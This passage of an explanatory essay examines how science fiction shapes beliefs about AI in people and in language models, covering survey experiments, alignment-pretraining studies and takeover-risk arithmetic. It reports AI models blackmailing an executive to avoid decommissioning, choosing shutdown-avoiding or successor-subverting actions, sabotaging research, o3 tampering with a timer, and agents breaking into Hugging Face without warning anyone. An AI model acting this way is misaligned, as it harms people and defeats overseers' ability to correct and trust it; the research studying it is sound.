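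Knowing the right answer didn't protect people. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) tested people before and after they read stories containing false facts. The false facts did as much damage to their answers on questions they had previously got right as on questions they hadn't known, even when they had given the right answer with the highest level of confidence.

These results weaken the common reply that everyone knows a film is only a film. However, the experiments tested small facts that have a right answer, and viewers know that a robot uprising is invented. The findings apply more naturally to what a film treats as background, such as the idea that an AI lives in one central computer or becomes conscious at a particular moment. A viewer who dismisses the uprising may still absorb these ideas. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not test beliefs about AI.

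### Science fiction and opinions about weapons

Stories may affect people's opinions differently from their knowledge of facts. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether this tactic works and described the results on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and television series they had seen. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

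Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans. The post describes this effect as strong but doesn't give its size.

The films may not have caused the fans' opposition, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy watching dangerous ones. Other surveys linking science-fiction viewing to attitudes to AI have the same weakness. The reminder is better evidence because the researchers decided who received it, but a list of titles is very little exposure to fiction. If most people already think of the Terminator when they hear about armed robots, as Yudkowsky's argument about memory implies, a list can hardly remind them of it further.

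Few of the respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views. They gave moral and tactical reasons instead, and Carpenter and Young conclude that the opposition comes mostly from legitimate fears about the weapons. They may well be right, but people's explanations are weak evidence of where their beliefs came from, because readers of short stories can believe they have always known something they learned an hour earlier.

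The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. People with a clearer understanding tended to associate the robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so tended to be more open to the technology. So a robot film can make viewers friendlier towards robots. But their understanding may feel clear without being accurate, because a writer designed the film's robot for a plot.

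The effect of a story can also be hard to guess from its subject. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which usually shows people living under a cruel government. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced trust in politics. A survey that measured only trust in government would have missed this effect. Surveys about AI could also miss effects of stories if they measure only whether people like or fear it.

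### Human words and frightening articles

AIs in films have human motives and personalities, and journalists often describe real systems in similar terms, saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that this language misleads the public. To test this, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited 900 Americans through a website that pays research participants and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

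Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each subject, the researchers prepared two versions with the same content but different wording. Participants read in one version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

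Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which here compare how likely the results were if the wording changed people's views with how likely they were if it didn't. For 12 of the 13 measures, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The remaining measure, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The wording may still have a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading.

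Another 97 participants read three unedited articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). These figures measure how strong the evidence of a change is, not how big the change was. Some of the change may have come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

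The results were inconclusive on whether these articles made people more worried about losing control of AI. The articles also seemed to have little or no effect on people's expectations about AI replacing workers. Readers apparently came away with a worse opinion of AI in general rather than new specific beliefs about it. If films work in the same way, their message that AI is dangerous may affect audiences more than their portrayal of AI as a person. But the articles were non-fiction, which readers have more reason to believe than a thriller.

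### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments showed people a film about a hostile AI and then asked what they expected real AI systems to do. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, *WarGames* or a film without machines, and question them before the film, just after it and some months later. They would have to ask about the separate conventions of AI fiction, for example whether viewers expect one AI or thousands of instances, and whether they think it would hate people or merely pursue a badly chosen goal. A film could leave someone's overall opinion of AI unchanged and still give them a false picture of how it would go wrong, which is Yudkowsky's main complaint.

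Even a good experiment would have trouble finding a proper comparison group, because people who have never seen *The Terminator* know it from jokes, adverts and pictures in the news. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of one more film, which might be almost nothing even if decades of films have had a large effect. The evidence on people supports a modest version of the critique, in which stories teach false details and sometimes shift attitudes, but nobody has measured how much they distort beliefs about AI.

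### Raising a model on different stories

Researchers can train a language model on text that rarely mentions the Terminator, but they can't raise a group of adults who have never heard of it. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. After pretraining alone, it continues whatever text it receives. If that text describes it as an AI assistant, the likely continuation depends on what AI assistants do in the text it learned from. If they often lie or seize power, the model may do so too, an idea that researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. People watching a film can try to allow for the fact that it is fiction, but in pretraining a model learns to predict a robot's lines in a film script just as it learns to predict a news report.

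Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of this idea, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each version learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The versions differed only in what the text contained about AI. For one, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI. For others, they added documents, about 1 percent of the text, in which AIs either misbehave or behave well in difficult situations.

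The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always serves an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, and based the one about the successor on the scenario *AI 2027*.

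Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million added documents, in formats such as research papers, news articles, lectures, science-fiction passages and film plot summaries. The documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers left the other 1,503 questions out of the documents to check whether a model had learned anything beyond the situations it had read about. This table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action after pretraining.

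| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45 percent is closer to that of a model with no firm tendency either way than to that of a villain. Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate, even though a model that knew nothing about AI might be expected to move towards 50 percent. The model may have fallen back on how people usually behave in text, though the experiment doesn't show this.

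The documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by only six points and made no difference on the held-out questions. This main result understates the effect such documents can have, because timing mattered a great deal. When the researchers added them only during roughly the last tenth of this training, the model chose the misaligned action 67 percent of the time on the matching questions and 60 percent on the held-out ones. When they added them in the last 1 percent, the rates were about 74 and 68 percent. Documents about well-behaved AIs also had the most effect when they came last, cutting both rates to about 1 percent.

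### What further training did

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, so that it becomes helpful and refuses dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training, then told each one that it was an AI assistant and repeated the test.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
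|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 41% | 39% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 26% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 27% | 19% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 12% | 10% |

After further training, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs was still the best, although slightly worse than before. Tice and colleagues suggest that this training was a poor match because its safety examples covered things like dangerous requests and toxic language rather than AIs that deceive people or seek power.

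Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs now misbehaved less than the models trained on ordinary text or on text with almost nothing about AI. One possible reason is that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Earlier research found something similar with toxic text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models given the bad examples only late in training still chose the misaligned action 47 or 48 percent of the time after the same further training. The researchers say they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns. They had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the differences could be chance.

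Ordinary training methods can also do much to reduce misaligned behavior. On the same questions, Olmo 3, an open model of about the same size that the researchers tested for comparison, chose the misaligned action 14 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AIs. Training on text about AI seems to matter, but its effect depends on the training that follows.

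### How much of this was fiction?

These results don't show how much of the effect comes from stories. The filter removed discussion of AI in general and negative mentions of intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL 9000. The removed text made up 9.3 percent of the main body of text and must have included a great deal of news, product announcements and research. It also included safety research, some of which describes in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. The filter could have removed both Omohundro's warning about the chess robot and the plot of *The Terminator*.

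The test may also favour safety research over films, because its questions came from texts about AI safety. A model that has read an essay on how an AI might tamper with its successor has already seen the situation a question describes, which it would not get from reading about Skynet firing missiles. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train one model with only the fiction about AI removed and another with only the non-fiction removed.

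Tice and colleagues tested whether cheerful fiction could help by itself. They rewrote public-domain stories to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a loyal artificial companion. This set contained about 880 million tokens. They also made nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents written around the test situations. When the researchers told a model that it was the being in the stories, it misbehaved less than the ordinary version. It had therefore learned something about that character, but this knowledge barely carried over to "an AI assistant".

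The researchers suggest that stories are mostly plot, scenery and other characters, so they contain little about how an AI should make decisions. For example, an AI companion on Huck's raft never has to choose whether to deceive the people who built it. The documents also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did, which may explain most of the gap. Either way, stories about a happy AI character do not seem to be enough to teach a small model how to behave in a crisis.

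### A blackmail test as the opening of a drama

Anthropic's researchers have studied a case that looks more like fiction, the company's 2025 experiment in which models blackmailed an executive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or some other part of the training might have done so. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

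Kutasov and colleagues now think that gaps in harmlessness training were largely responsible for the blackmail by Claude 4 models in a test. Nearly all of the harmlessness training Anthropic gave these models consisted of conversations with a user, but in the test the model acts by itself and sends emails. The researchers think the model treats such a prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acts as it learned in pretraining that an AI in that position would. They say it most likely learned this from science fiction.

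Some evidence suggests that the model is playing a character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, and that the model lost some of that behaviour when it played someone else. The model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name was only part of the problem.

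A model can continue a text the way thrillers usually go without concluding that it is in one. Characters in thrillers also believe that the events are real. The idea that the model was following the conventions of thrillers is therefore compatible with an earlier result, that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was a test, although one might expect the reverse if the model took the prompt for fiction.

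The explanations that models write before they blackmail don't mention stories. In one sample, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that decommissioning would stop it from doing so, and that it therefore has to act. Omohundro made the same argument about a chess robot. The model might have learned it from science fiction or from essays on AI safety, or worked it out from the goal the researchers wrote into the scenario. The test can't show which.

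### Training on better stories

If a model has learned bad expectations from stories, better stories might correct them. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write fiction about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour in staged tests of this kind. Training on a larger set of stories combined with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

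The stories caused only part of that fall. The best estimate of their effect comes from an experiment in which the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the other documents, and misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Many of the stories show an AI that stays calm in hard conversations and doesn't dwell on its mistakes, which the researchers call good "mental health". They aren't sure this theme matters, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

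Stories seem to have helped Anthropic's models but done little for the small models of Tice and colleagues. The two groups used different models and tests, so it isn't certain why the results differ. One likely reason is that Tice and colleagues often gave the AI a supporting role in somebody else's adventure, whereas Anthropic's stories narrate what the AI is thinking and why it makes its decisions. Larger models may also be better at applying a lesson from a story to a different situation, as Tice and colleagues suggest.

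Explaining the reasons also helped in training that involved no fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI turns down temptations much like those in the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also had the AI discuss its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient method used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these cut the rate to about 1 percent. Anthropic could have fixed most of the problem without stories, but stories may still be one of its causes.

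Like Tice and colleagues' questions, these tests are staged. They cover a handful of scenarios, and Anthropic designed both the tests and the training. Its later models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5, score zero on the blackmail tests, but the researchers say this doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Many of the faults seen in real agents, such as o3's tampering with a timer, look more like learned cheating than like a scene from a film.

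Kutasov and colleagues also found that the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model still hasn't fully identified with the character Anthropic wrote for it.

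## Whether the filter makes fiction overstate or understate the danger

The needs of a plot lead fiction to overstate some parts of the danger from AI and understate others. A film can exaggerate both how often machines turn on people and how well people cope when that happens. If stories affect how much people worry about AI, they could cause too much worry or too little.

### Five parts of the danger

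Films clearly overstate how often an AI turns hostile, since their plots need conflict. Real models hold millions of conversations a day, and in nearly all of them the AI never turns hostile. Films exaggerate only hostility, however, and they show few machines like OpenAI's o3, which altered a timer to get a better score without ill will toward anyone.

Films also make warnings easier to see, because the audience has to notice the danger and the hero has to learn of it in time to act. By contrast, the Medicare portal raised no alarm. Films leave out some real warnings, though. METR reported o3's cheating a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and a plot in which the machine wakes up at 2:14 a.m. has no room for a year of test reports. On balance, films probably make the danger look easier to catch than it is.

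Films understate how likely people are to lose, since most expensive ones end in victory. They also understate how complete a loss could be. Bostrom separates "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to live with, from "terminal" ones. Skynet kills about three billion people in a day, but humanity wins the war in 2029, so by his definition the disaster is endurable. The story needs someone left alive to follow. Bostrom points out that history has a similar gap, because only planets that escaped destruction have anyone to study their past. Our ancestors' survival is therefore weak evidence that our species is hard to kill.

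The remaining part is the harm AI does without revolting, through fraud, lost jobs or unfair loan decisions. Blockbusters rarely show it. Fiction therefore overstates one of the five parts and mostly understates the other four, but that overstatement may outweigh the understatements.

### Why the total could go either way

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who learns about AI only from films concludes that an AI revolts in 90 percent of possible futures and that people lose 10 percent of those revolts. She therefore puts the chance of human defeat at 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. An analyst who has never seen a film thinks a revolt has a 20 percent chance of happening and that people would have a 60 percent chance of losing it. He puts the chance of human defeat at 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent.

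The films make revolts look 4.5 times too likely and defeats 6 times too unlikely, so overall they understate the danger. If the analyst had put the chance of a revolt at 10 percent, his total would be 6 percent, below the film-goer's 9 percent, and the films would overstate the danger. The table gives his total for other estimates of that chance.

| Analyst's chance of a revolt | People lose 30% of revolts | People lose 60% | People lose 90% |
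|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| 40% | 12% | 24% | 36% |

The other parts of the danger can change the result too. Suppose the analyst gets his 60 percent by assuming that people notice a revolt in time in a third of cases, and that they lose 20 percent of the time when they notice in time and 80 percent when they notice too late. If they noticed in time in two-thirds of cases, they would lose 40 percent of revolts, and his total would fall to 8 percent, just below the film-goer's.

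Suppose the analyst thinks half of all defeats would be permanent, while only one in ten is permanent in the films. The film-goer then expects a permanent defeat with a probability of 0.9 percent and the analyst with a probability of 4 percent. The films therefore slightly overstate the chance of a defeat but greatly understate the chance of a permanent one. The analyst may also think people could lose control gradually, without a revolt. If that has a 5 percent chance in the 80 percent of futures without a revolt, it adds 4 points and brings his total back to 12 percent.

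Viewers don't take their probabilities straight from films, and they may discount some parts more than others. A viewer who knows that the hero usually wins might ignore the happy ending but keep the idea that machines revolt. Combining the films' 90 percent chance of revolt with the analyst's 60 percent chance of defeat after a revolt gives a 54 percent chance of defeat overall, far above the analyst's own estimate. Another viewer might find robot revolts silly but still assume that people would deal with any trouble. Combining the analyst's 20 percent chance of revolt with the films' 10 percent chance of defeat gives only 2 percent. Nobody has measured which of these mistakes is more common.

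### Dull disasters and dull successes

Bostrom's argument about good-story bias is the best-known reason to think fiction understates the danger. He thinks correcting for the bias would shift probability towards the disasters that are hardest to turn into a plot, and would "possibly" raise the overall risk.

Whether correcting for the filter raises the estimated risk of existential disaster depends on which outcomes lose probability and which gain it. Moving probability from a film's robot army, which the heroes defeat, to a sudden extinction raises the estimate, because only the extinction is an existential disaster. But filmmakers also avoid futures in which AI causes no great trouble, which are just as dull as extinction, so the correction should give those futures more probability too.

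Suppose a reader starts with the invented probabilities in the first column below. She might correct for good-story bias by halving the probabilities of both dramatic futures and dividing the difference between the two dull ones, in proportion to their original probabilities. Alternatively, she might decide that films are right about how often machines attack but too optimistic about the outcome, and move half the probability of a repelled attack to extinction.

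| Future | Before correcting | Dramatic futures halved | Half the repelled attacks become extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People repel an attack | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| People fight a war and lose for good | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Sudden extinction | 5% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Nothing dramatic | 55% | 73.3% | 55% |
| **Total chance of a terminal disaster** | **15%** | **11.7%** | **30%** |

Both corrections account for good-story bias, but one lowers the estimated danger and the other doubles it, so Bostrom was right to write "possibly." He did think the danger was high. In 2002 he put the chance of an existential disaster from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, at 25 percent or more, but he called this his subjective opinion.

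He also doesn't claim that psychology shows which way people err. About three-quarters of drivers think they are safer than the typical driver, which suggests that people underrate dangers to themselves. But many researchers believe the public overrates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, and one study he cites found that the public's estimates could be roughly rational. He warns that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to the end of humanity.

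### Robot revolts and the pool of worry

The opposing argument is that a century of stories about robot revolts has taught people to expect one. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at how often people make this argument. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI risk from episodes up to March 2026 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme popular in the technology industry. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation.

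Two guests on the optimistic side blamed fiction for the fear of a robot takeover. According to the summary of their reasoning, a hundred years of takeover stories have made a takeover seem like the logical next step, people also overestimate how intelligent robots are, and the fear therefore comes from culture rather than a rational assessment. Truong and colleagues report how many guests made each argument but don't name them.

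This argument is rare, making up two of the optimists' 101 arguments about human extinction. Four other guests said that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out more concrete concerns. More common reasons for optimism were that superintelligence isn't close (ten guests) and that machines lack the drives evolution gave people (five), which is also Pinker's view.

The pessimists rarely argued from a film plot either. Four described a hostile uprising like that of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster. Twelve argued that a very capable AI could pursue goals that have no place for people, which requires no hostility. Guests on this podcast are often researchers and executives, so they may rely on films less than most people do. A guest could also have picked up a belief from a film and defended it with other reasons, which a count of stated arguments wouldn't reveal.

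The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, make a fuller case that people worry too much about machines like Skynet. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whom followers treat as having exceptional powers. Conservationists know that the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think disasters also differ in charisma, and that Skynet, like the tiger, has a lot of it.

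They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's claim that people have a "finite pool of worry". If that is right, worry about Skynet uses up attention that people could give to climate change, to workers who lose their jobs to AI, or to the energy used to train AI models.

Agar and Vilaça also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of changes in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a well-made film. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects most of humanity, made people ask whether this could happen. Viewers who looked it up in *Scientific American* would have read that no fungus of that genus invades fish, amphibians or mammals. The series was an extrinsic cause for worry, whereas a study that found the fungus in mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's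 abilities were an intrinsic cause for worrying a little more about superintelligence.

This distinction is useful, but it can't show that people worry too much. For that, Agar and Vilaça would need an estimate of how much worry superintelligence deserves, and they say they offer none. A film could raise someone's worry for a bad reason and leave it closer to the right level. They allow for this when they discuss *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change sets off an ice age within days. Climate scientists don't take that plot seriously, but the film may have brought concern about the climate closer to what it should be.

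They add that an AI like Skynet would be very different from a language model, which is unlikely to find nuclear launch codes in its training text. This is a good reason to doubt Skynet's plan but a weaker reason to doubt other plans, because an agent can look for information it wasn't trained on, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more concerned about catastrophes, but they stayed just as concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. The experiments used headlines, so they don't show what decades of films have done. They also measured individuals' worries,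 not parliamentary time or space on newspaper front pages, which may be much more limited.

To correct for charisma, Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance". Before insurers price holiday cover, they list everything that could go wrong, from lost luggage to kidnapping. Agar and Vilaça want people from many cultures to list possible causes of extinction in the same way, before anyone decides how much to worry about each. Bostrom would probably approve, since he also thinks dull threats get too little attention. But his dull threats include an AI that kills everyone without a fight, which is unlikely to inspire a film franchise. A good list could therefore increase people's worry about AI even if it made them worry less about Skynet.

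### "It's just science fiction" and "the films warned us"

People often use fiction as a shortcut in public debates about AI. Some dismiss a warning because it sounds like a film, and others say the films have turned out to be right.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), associates people who urge caution with Frankenstein and the Terminator, and often dismisses them as Luddites or communists. This doesn't address the arguments of people who urge caution without mentioning either story.

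Andreessen made better arguments on Fridman's podcast, where he said that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Those objections would apply even if nobody had ever made a film about AI, and a critic can answer them by proposing a test.

A film's resemblance to real events is weak evidence that fiction judges the danger accurately, because film-makers have imagined so many futures that some were bound to resemble whatever happened. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems, NPR gave its discussion of killer-AI films a title that included the words "Hollywood saw it coming". But if each of the 142 films with AI that Cave and colleagues counted had an independent 2 percent chance of resembling the biggest AI story of a given year, the probability that at least one would do so would be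 1 − 0.98<sup>142</sup>, or about 94 percent. Journalists are then likely to write about the film that fits and leave out the rest.

Neither the existence of films about AI takeovers nor a warning's resemblance to one should change anyone's estimate of the danger much. Such films sell tickets whether or not the danger is real, so suppose the probability that they would exist is 99 percent if a takeover were a serious risk and 98 percent if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, and someone who began with a 10 percent probability of serious risk should raise it only to 10.1 percent. A warning's resemblance to a film is no reason to lower the estimate either, because discounting a story doesn't mean believing the opposite.

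The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about the danger because it shows what some agents did when they had a hard task and weak supervision. The strength of that evidence doesn't depend on films like *Ex Machina*.

Researchers can take a version of the shortcut too. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare Andreessen's manifesto with a text from Yudkowsky's institute that warns of extinction and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute that focuses on the harm AI does to marginalised people now. They treat all three as "imaginaries", or shared visions of the future that shape policy, and argue that each can narrow the options governments consider. They may be right about that effect, but a vision can influence policy and also be accurate, so calling a warning an imaginary doesn't show that it is wrong.

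### Evidence that would change the estimate

An argument can change the estimated probability of disaster if it bears on one part of the danger and would come out differently in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Suppose researchers find that a cheap kind of training stops models from resisting their developers, even in situations the training didn't cover. If this result is three times as likely when no revolt is coming as when one is, the analyst should lower his estimate of the chance of a revolt from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If he still expects people to lose 60 percent of revolts, his estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 12 percent to under 5 percent.

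Evidence can also raise the total. Suppose a test finds that AI systems seldom report other AI systems that misbehave, and that this result is twice as likely if people would lose a revolt as if they would win. His estimate of the chance that people would lose then rises from 60 to 75 percent, and his total rises from 12 to 15 percent.

Truong and colleagues trace disagreements back to the points where two people's reasoning first separates, which helps identify what evidence to look for. In arguments about extinction, about two-thirds of these points concerned how things work or what will happen, and only 11 percent concerned what is good or bad. They compare the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and their disagreement comes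 down to three questions.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. METR's time horizons and records of how quickly developers fix the faults they find are both relevant to this question. LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether many good AIs could contain a bad one. The July agents are some evidence against the idea that good AIs could do this, since the investigators found none that warned a person. But nearly all of those agents were copies of one model, and a defender could use different models.

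The remaining question is whether the history of safety engineering applies when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and Yampolskiy argues that people would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Researchers can't test this directly, but they could record how often new AI safeguards work the first time anyone relies on them, in cases where a failure is tolerable. The isolation that was supposed to keep OpenAI's agents apart in July would count as a failure. The record would also need to include safeguards that worked the first time, which are harder to find because news outlets seldom report them.
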